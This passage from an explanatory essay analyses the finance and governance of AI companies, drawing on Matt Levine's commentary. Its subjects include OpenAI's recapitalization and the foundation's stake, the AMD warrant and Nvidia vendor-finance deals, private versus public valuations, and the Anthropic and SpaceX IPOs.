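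Microsoft accepted a smaller share of OpenAI's profits if they were modest, in exchange for removing the cap on what it could earn. By May 2026 OpenAI was preparing for a stock market listing at a valuation close to $1 trillion, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*. At that valuation, a 27 percent stake would be worth about $270 billion, nearly twice the cap that Levine assumed.

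### Whether the charity got enough

The foundation made the opposite trade, swapping its right to very little of OpenAI's first few hundred billion dollars of profit and everything above the caps for about 26 percent of the stock. By Levine's numbers, the two are worth the same if total profits are about $360 billion. The foundation is better off with its shares if profits are lower, and far better off if OpenAI disappoints, but it has given up a lot if profits are higher. At $1 trillion, it would have received $733 billion under the old arrangement, compared with $260 billion from its shares.

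Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* bases the critics' case on outcomes in which OpenAI becomes extremely valuable. He uses Levine's estimate that the capped layers stopped at about $272 billion, and notes that OpenAI wanted to go public at $1 trillion and was still a bet on extreme success. He also quotes the journalist Garrison Lovely, who used the economist Anton Korinek's estimates of what AGI could be worth to value OpenAI at $30.9 trillion. Microsoft's capped claim would have been less than 1 percent of that, with most of the rest going to the nonprofit. Lovely conceded that it is tempting to dismiss such numbers as fantasy, but called it "a fantasy constructed in large part by OpenAI".

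That is a fair reply to a company that had told its investors to wonder about money after AGI, but it doesn't establish what the charity's claim was worth in 2025. A 1% chance of $30 trillion is worth $300 billion before any discount for time, and a 0.1% chance is worth $30 billion. The foundation's right to extra shares also returns some of the upside. The waterfall leaves out newer investors with uncapped returns who would have taken part of the profits. The charity's claim would also have lost much of its value if the old structure had kept OpenAI from raising money. The critics are right that the foundation gave up most of its claim on the most extreme outcomes, the ones OpenAI had designed the cap for. Whether $130 billion was a fair price depends on the odds of those outcomes and on caps that OpenAI has not made public.

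OpenAI denied acting illegally. In a May 2025 letter to California's attorney general, it wrote that it "is and will remain fully compliant" with its legal obligations and that many of its opponents' legal arguments would "collapse under a fair account of the facts" (OpenAI, 2025). Altman described the change as "not a sale", and Taylor argued that the foundation now had a direct path to major resources before AGI arrived. The foundation planned to commit $25 billion, at first to health and to making society more resilient to AI. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that by the end of 2025 the foundation's OpenAI stock was worth about $140.2 billion and its rights to further shares $26.8 billion. The foundation made about $41 million in grants that year.

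Musk's lawsuit could have tested the conversion in court, but it failed because he sued too late. On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to reach that conclusion, Michigan Public (2026) reported. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed his claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. She also dismissed the claim that Microsoft had aided the breach, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. OpenAI's lawyers had argued that Musk donated without conditions and that the company had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind. The jury never decided whether anyone had wronged the charity. Musk said he would appeal and insisted that the only question was when the theft had happened, The Decoder (2026) reported.

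### What control the foundation kept

The attorneys general of Delaware and California had more influence than Musk did. Both could have gone to court to stop the recapitalization, and both set conditions for allowing it. Under the Delaware terms, which JD Supra's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments* summarizes, only the foundation can appoint and remove the company's directors, and the company must put public safety ahead of shareholders' interests. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that a safety committee of the foundation's board can stop a product's release. Within a year, the foundation had to have at least two directors who were not on the company's board. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) announced concessions on safety and on the use of charitable assets, along with OpenAI's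 promise to stay in the state.

These powers are strong on paper, but so were the old board's. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told the Inquirer that the foundation's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. The firing of Altman is a fairly clear counterexample, although on balance its result supports Weissman's argument.

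A more specific problem is that the two boards overlap. *OpenAI Report Card* counts 11 directors at the foundation, nine of whom also sit on the company's board. The other two are Zico Kolter and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. The review concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". Taylor called the arrangement the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry, which could be true even if the review is right, because standards in the rest of the industry are not high.

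Owning stock also gives the charity a reason to hesitate before halting a model. Levine defended the 2023 board on the grounds that its members had no money at stake and could therefore judge calmly whether to stop. The present directors oversee a charity whose wealth is almost entirely OpenAI shares. If they halt an important model and the company's valuation falls by a tenth, the foundation loses about $14 billion that it could have spent on curing diseases. The charity's old claim on profits above the caps also gave it a financial interest in OpenAI's success, but that claim paid out only if the company succeeded on an enormous scale.

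The foundation could escape this conflict by selling its 26 percent stake. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, points out that a special Class N share lets the foundation control the company's board even if it sells the whole stake, and wants the US Securities and Exchange Commission to look into OpenAI's structure. Public shareholders might well object to a controlling owner with no money in the company, but the arrangement could be better for the mission. The foundation would be in roughly the same position as the 2023 board, able to choose who runs OpenAI and indifferent to the share price, except that it would have more than $100 billion from the sale.

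## Financing and valuing AI companies

OpenAI wanted ordinary shares partly because it needed to sell a lot of them. In the weeks before the October 2025 recapitalization, it was ordering chips and data centers that its revenue could not pay for, and Levine repeatedly wrote columns about how it might finance them.

"The essence of finance is time travel," Levine wrote on 13 October in *OpenAI Keeps Doing Deals* (Levine, 2025). His example is a widget factory. A bank lends you money today to build the factory, and you repay the loan from future widget sales. The bank is willing to lend because it employs people who understand widgets and because you have sold them at a profit before.

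Suppose the factory costs $100 million and the bank charges 6 percent. If the factory runs for ten years, it has to clear $13.6 million a year to repay the loan with interest. AI chips bought with the same money would have to clear $23.7 million a year if they stayed useful for five years, and $37.4 million if better chips made them obsolete after three. Nobody has much experience of how long these chips stay useful, so a lender can't be sure which figure applies. It also has to guess what the chips will produce and whether anyone will pay for it.

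The lender also has less to seize if things go wrong. Two weeks earlier, *The Perfect AI Startup* (Levine, 2025) had listed two sources of value at a big AI lab. One is a product that loses a lot of money now but has "some plausible path to making a gajillion dollars eventually". The other is the researchers, whose market value Levine put at $10 million or more each. A bank can't repossess researchers as it could a factory, and they can resign, as OpenAI's staff threatened to do in 2023.

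Shareholders are better suited to this kind of risk. A bank that charges 6 percent needs about seventeen good loans to make up for one total loss, while a shareholder who makes a hundred times her money on one company can afford to lose everything on dozens of others. According to the summary in AllMind's *OpenAI Keeps Doing Deals*, Levine's column later draws a similar contrast between bank loans and startup funding.

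According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had raised about $64 billion by January 2026 and had reportedly committed to $1.4 trillion of data-center spending by 2033. Some of the money to cover the gap would have to come from the companies that wanted to sell it chips.

### The AMD warrants

On 6 October 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy six gigawatts' worth of chips from Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), a smaller competitor of Nvidia. (The industry measures large orders by the electricity the chips will use.) AMD in turn gave OpenAI warrants, which are rights to buy new shares at a fixed price. The Daily Star's *OpenAI takes its cut for expanding the AI boom* reports that the warrants cover up to 160 million shares, or about 10 percent of AMD, at one cent each. OpenAI gets the first batch after AMD ships the first of its new MI450 chips. The other batches depend on further deliveries, technical milestones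 and AMD's share price.

By noon AMD's stock was up about 29 percent, at $213, which made the company worth about $78 billion more than on Friday. In that day's column, *OpenAI Is Good at Deals* (Levine, 2025), Levine imagined a negotiation in which OpenAI asks for six gigawatts of chips and AMD quotes a price of $78 billion. The announcement had just raised AMD's market value by the same amount, so that gain could almost cover the price of the chips.

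Siegler quotes the serious version of the argument, which is that anyone could predict the announcement would make AMD more valuable, so "Why not use that value to subsidize the deal?" OpenAI could have bought AMD shares on the market, but Levine thought that "might look like insider trading", while buying them from AMD was fine.

At $213 each, 160 million shares are worth about $34 billion, and OpenAI would pay $1.6 million for them. If the chips cost $78 billion, OpenAI would get back 44 percent of the price in stock. According to TBPN Digest (2025), Doug O'Laughlin of the research firm SemiAnalysis similarly estimated that $40 billion of purchases would unlock roughly $20 billion of warrants. Chip purchases by OpenAI's partners, including Oracle, count toward the total. Arpu calls the arrangement "a massive kickback", which is roughly accurate, although kickbacks are usually secret and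 this arrangement is public.

AMD's existing shareholders pay for this discount, because the new shares would reduce their stake in the company by about 9 percent. Investors knew about the warrants and still bid the stock up by 29 percent, so they evidently thought nine-tenths of AMD with OpenAI as a customer was worth more than all of AMD without it.

The timing is less favorable for OpenAI, which has to buy chips before it receives AMD shares. The companies withheld the detailed conditions (XPU.pub, 2025), so this example assumes that the chips and warrants come in six equal batches. OpenAI first needs $13 billion for a gigawatt of chips. It then receives about 27 million AMD shares, which it can sell for $5.7 billion at $213 each and put toward the second gigawatt. If AMD's stock has fallen to $100, the batch brings in only $2.7 billion, and OpenAI may never get some later batches of shares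 because the stock is below the required price targets. Traders call this wrong-way risk, because the subsidy shrinks when investors lose faith in AI, which is also when OpenAI would have the most trouble raising money elsewhere.

AMD made much the same deal with Meta in February 2026. Meta agreed to buy six gigawatts of chips and received warrants for the same number of shares at the same price, according to Mentat's *The penny-warrant template*. Meta makes large profits from advertising and could have paid in full, so AMD was probably using the warrants to win big customers, whether or not they were short of cash.

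### Supplier finance and circular financing

Suppliers have long helped customers pay. A tractor maker, for example, lends a farmer the price of a tractor, and the farmer repays the loan by selling wheat to other people. In circular financing, a supplier funds a customer that then spends the money on the supplier's products, so the supplier can book a sale before anyone outside the arrangement has paid for anything.

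A couple of weeks before the AMD deal, OpenAI made a deal with Nvidia that the technology analyst Benedict Evans (2025), in *12 October 2025*, described as vendor finance worth $100 billion. Nvidia was also joining a $20 billion funding round for xAI. If Nvidia pays OpenAI $10 billion for shares and OpenAI spends that money on Nvidia's chips, Nvidia gets its cash back, reports $10 billion of sales and owns $10 billion of OpenAI stock. In effect, it has traded chips for shares. If the shares turn out to be worthless, Nvidia will have reported $10 billion of revenue for chips it gave away.

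AMD put no cash into OpenAI, so the warrants it gave OpenAI are closer to a discount on its chips. The deal would become circular if OpenAI sold its AMD shares to pay for AMD chips, because buyers of AMD's stock would then be funding AMD's sales.

The worry is that these deals inflate demand. A subsidized order looks like any other order, so the supplier's stock rises, and the supplier can use its more valuable stock to subsidize the next order. Advisorpedia's *$100B AI Deals and Soaring Stocks* points out that AMD's market value rose by roughly the full amount of the proposed sales. That is a very generous reaction, since AMD has to make the chips and keeps only part of the price as profit.

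But a chipmaker is better placed than a bank to take the risk. It knows how long its chips last and how its next generation will affect their value. If a customer fails to pay, the chipmaker loses what the chips cost to make, which is less than what it charges for them. A supplier that owns shares in its customer also profits if the customer does well, while a bank earns only interest. In AMD's deal, OpenAI earns most of its warrants only as AMD delivers chips, so AMD's shareholders will have given up little if the project ends early.

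Spreading a risk among suppliers doesn't make it small if they all depend on the same customer. O'Laughlin argued that OpenAI was tying every chip and cloud company to its own survival, so that they would all have a reason to rescue it if it ran short of cash.

Whether the deals are inflating demand depends on how much money comes in from outside, and OpenAI brings in a fair amount. Its net revenue was running at $50 billion a year at the end of September 2026, up 77 percent, according to Financial Times figures that Deutscher (2026) cites in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*. The same article puts OpenAI's chip and data-center commitments at more than $665 billion, or about thirteen years of revenue at that rate. Other counts are higher, probably because they include different contracts and periods. The data firm PitchBook (2026) counted over $1.15 trillion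 of commitments and warned that they "do not flex downward", although revenue does. So the demand is real, but OpenAI has ordered enough to serve several times as much. AMD's deal makes sense as a discount even if OpenAI grows slowly, while Nvidia's investment depends much more on OpenAI growing enough to support its orders.

### Private prices and public ones

Valuation comes up in several of the podcast's episodes. The explanations here are standard finance, and the hosts may have made different points.

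On 31 January 2025 the hosts discussed the DeepSeek shock. Nvidia had just lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day, according to WNYC Studios' *Brooke Talks AI With Ed Zitron*, although its current sales had not changed. A simple formula shows how this is possible. If a company will earn $1 next year, its profits grow at a rate *g* forever and investors require a return of *r*, the company is worth 1/(*r* − *g*). With a required return of 10 percent and growth of 5 percent, it is worth $20. If growth is 4 percent instead, it is worth $16.67, a sixth less, even though next year's profit is the same.

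NPR's *How DeepSeek changed the market's mind* describes how DeepSeek's cheap model also changed investors' views about which companies would profit from AI. Cheaper AI hurts chip sellers if their customers end up needing fewer chips, but it helps companies that buy AI to use in their own business. Investors could therefore be right that AI would change the economy and still choose the wrong stocks.

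On 28 March the topics included "OpenAI's lack of stock volatility" and "real-time-ish private stock prices". Volatility is how much a price moves around. If a company is worth $100 billion in January, $60 billion in June and $110 billion in December, but sells shares only in January and December, its price record shows just a 10 percent rise, and its investors appear to have taken hardly any risk. Critics of private investments call this "volatility laundering". Bloomberg lists the term among the topics of the hosts' March 2026 interview with the fund manager Boaz Weinstein.

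OpenAI's own price has since become a good example.

| Date | Event | OpenAI's valuation |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Recapitalization | $500 billion |
| March 2026 | Investors put in $122 billion | $852 billion |
| 10 August 2026 | OpenAI buys back $7 billion of employees' shares | $852 billion |
| Mid-September 2026 | Investors make offers; OpenAI wants more | $1.2 trillion offered, $1.5 trillion wanted |
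| Late September 2026 | OpenAI seeks $30 billion | At least $1.4 trillion |
| 6 November 2026 | OpenAI receives $11 billion | $1.25 trillion |

Quartz (2026) gives a valuation of $730 billion for the March round. That figure most likely excludes the $122 billion of new cash, which brings it to exactly $852 billion. The valuation then stayed the same for five months, while OpenAI's growth slowed and recovered. In June, Altman told his advisers that he would not take the company public for less than $1 trillion, even if that meant waiting until 2027. News of the likely delay left OpenAI's valuation unchanged, but shares in SoftBank, a Japanese investor whose stake in OpenAI was heading for about $65 billion, fell 13 percent, The Decoder reported.

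Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* that, five weeks after the August buyback, investors were offering to value the company at $1.2 trillion. OpenAI's value had almost certainly been moving all along, rather than staying flat for five months and then rising 40 percent in five weeks. PitchBook (2026) had argued in a July note that a gap between OpenAI's price and its fundamentals "persists only while nobody has to clear a book", that is, while the company doesn't have to find buyers for a whole offering of shares.

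Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, the most ever in an IPO, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reports that the stock opened at $111.50, which valued the company at $2.01 trillion, and closed at $97.17, or about $1.75 trillion. Anthropic's market value fell by roughly a quarter of a trillion dollars in an afternoon, though its business presumably changed little in that time.

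### Musk's mergers and the trillion-dollar IPO

The podcast discussed the valuations of X and xAI on 4 April 2025, just after Musk had combined the companies through an exchange of shares. If the two sides agree that xAI is worth $80 billion and X $20 billion, X's owners get a fifth of the combined company. They would also get a fifth at $800 billion and $200 billion, because the ratio of the valuations determines the split in a merger without cash. The totals matter more later, when the company sells shares to outsiders and negotiations start from its last valuation. Musk controlled both companies, so no independent buyer was testing either number.

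The topics of the 12 December 2025 episode included trillion-dollar IPOs and "getting in on the third floor". The phrase is presumably a joke about getting in on the ground floor, which ordinary investors can no longer do because companies stay private for so long. Ignoring dilution, someone who bought OpenAI shares at the $86 billion valuation had made more than fourteen times her money when the valuation reached $1.25 trillion. For someone who bought at $1.25 trillion to do as well, OpenAI would need to be worth $18 trillion. Apple, the most valuable company in the world, was worth $5.1 trillion in November 2026.

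The hosts also discussed data centers in orbit, an extreme case of financial time travel because the company pays for rockets and satellites years before it sells any computing. At a required return of 10 percent, a five-year delay cuts the present value of the profits by 38 percent. In *When good money goes bad*, the business professor Rory McDonald (2026) writes that SpaceX's IPO filing described AI computing satellites by 2028. McDonald borrows an analyst's phrase, "Ponzi scheme of ambition", for companies that keep announcing bigger plans to support a rising valuation. The phrase is unfair if the plans work, because SpaceX has a real business launching rockets and a Ponzi scheme has none.

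By 6 February 2026, the podcast had turned to SpaceX's merger with xAI. Bloomberg had listed "a $1.5 trillion valuation for Twitter" among the previous week's topics, which can be read as a joke about X becoming part of xAI and xAI part of SpaceX. The merger gave xAI a parent that could pay for its computing and would soon have a listed stock. SpaceX's shareholders took on xAI's costs in exchange for a share of any future earnings. Another topic, "Twitter debt", referred to the remaining debt from Musk's 2022 buyout. Lenders generally benefit when a larger company takes responsibility for a loan.

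SpaceX went public in June 2026, raised about $75 billion and ended its first day worth $2.1 trillion. ABC News reports that it was worth about $1.95 trillion by the time of Anthropic's debut. That valuation covers rockets, satellite internet, a chatbot and a social network, so nobody can work out from it what investors think xAI is worth.

### Levine on the economics of AI

The episode of 27 March 2026 covered "AI taking all the jobs" and "universal basic index funds". The second phrase looks like a variation on universal basic income, in which a government pays everyone a regular sum. An index fund owns a small piece of every company in a stock index. If AI moves income from workers to the owners of companies, a government could make everyone a part owner through such a fund.

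The gift would be too small. Anthropic's market value at the end of its first day of trading, divided among the world's 8.2 billion people, is about $213 each, which at a 4 percent return pays less than $9 a year. Shares could replace wages only if companies became enormously more valuable, which might well happen if AI took all the jobs. An S&P 500 fund would also have missed much of the boom so far, because OpenAI was private and neither SpaceX nor Anthropic had joined the index by the day Anthropic began trading.

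Levine had discussed the same problem earlier that month, in How to Be Better Human's *How to understand money stuff* (2026). He described money as a way to track people's claims on society, which they earn by doing things for others and spend to get others to do things for them. If a computer can do everything, most people have no way to earn new claims. Unless someone changes the rules, he said, "Sam Altman has all the money because he owns the AI". He called this outcome dystopian but thought such worries were "probably overblown and science fictionalized".

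He joked about investors who backed AI companies without clear business plans, but he also said, "It's not clear that it's wrong on the part of the investor." He summarized OpenAI's business model as "we'll ask the AI to tell us how to make money", and he had made fun of a startup that raised a fortune while refusing to explain its plans. He admitted that he had exaggerated, that the startup had since launched a product people liked, and that OpenAI's early investors had made a hundred times their money without asking hard questions.

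### A skeptic and an investor

The writer Ed Zitron thinks it is wrong. According to *What Happens If OpenAI Dies?* (Tiarsmith, 2026), he argued in August 2026 that OpenAI needed $100 billion to $200 billion a year to survive and that its growth was slowing when it had to speed up. His claim about growth has held up poorly, since OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from about $40 billion in mid-August to $50 billion at the end of September. His claim about funding looks better. *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that by December OpenAI had cut its fundraising target to $20 billion and moved its IPO to the first half of 2027. It had secured only the $11 billion from November. A financial adviser told the Financial Times that none of their wealthy clients wanted to invest and that there had been "lots of arm twisting" of existing investors,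 according to *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026).

SoftBank has made the opposite bet, with a $65 billion stake. An investor who buys at a $1.25 trillion valuation and wants 10 percent a year needs OpenAI to be worth about $3.2 trillion in ten years. If its shares then trade at 25 times profits, OpenAI has to earn about $130 billion a year. It lost roughly $21 billion in 2025 by most accounts, and McDonald writes that OpenAI does not expect a profit before 2030. Believers usually mention Amazon, which lost money for years after its IPO. McDonald replies that Amazon could have been profitable early on but chose to grow instead, and it isn't clear that OpenAI has that choice. Still, revenue that grows 77 percent a year doubles in about fifteen months, and a few more years of that would make $130 billion of profit seem much less far-fetched.

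Levine doesn't predict which of them will be right. On the podcast How to Be a Better Human, he said that a good trader who sees an easy profit asks why anyone is paying her to take it. SoftBank can reasonably answer that it supplies money for something that may fail completely. Levine also pointed out that a bet with a 70 percent chance of success loses 30 percent of the time, so a collapse wouldn't prove that the investors had been foolish.

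His description of a financial crisis is more useful for deciding how much to worry. He said a crisis happens when someone borrows short-term from people who think their money is safe and puts it into long-term bets, which he called "magic beans". OpenAI's shareholders know they own something risky, and they can't demand their money back. If the company failed, they would lose a great deal, but there would be no bank-style run. But those who lend against its data centers may believe they have made a safe loan to a landlord, even though repayment depends on OpenAI paying the rent.
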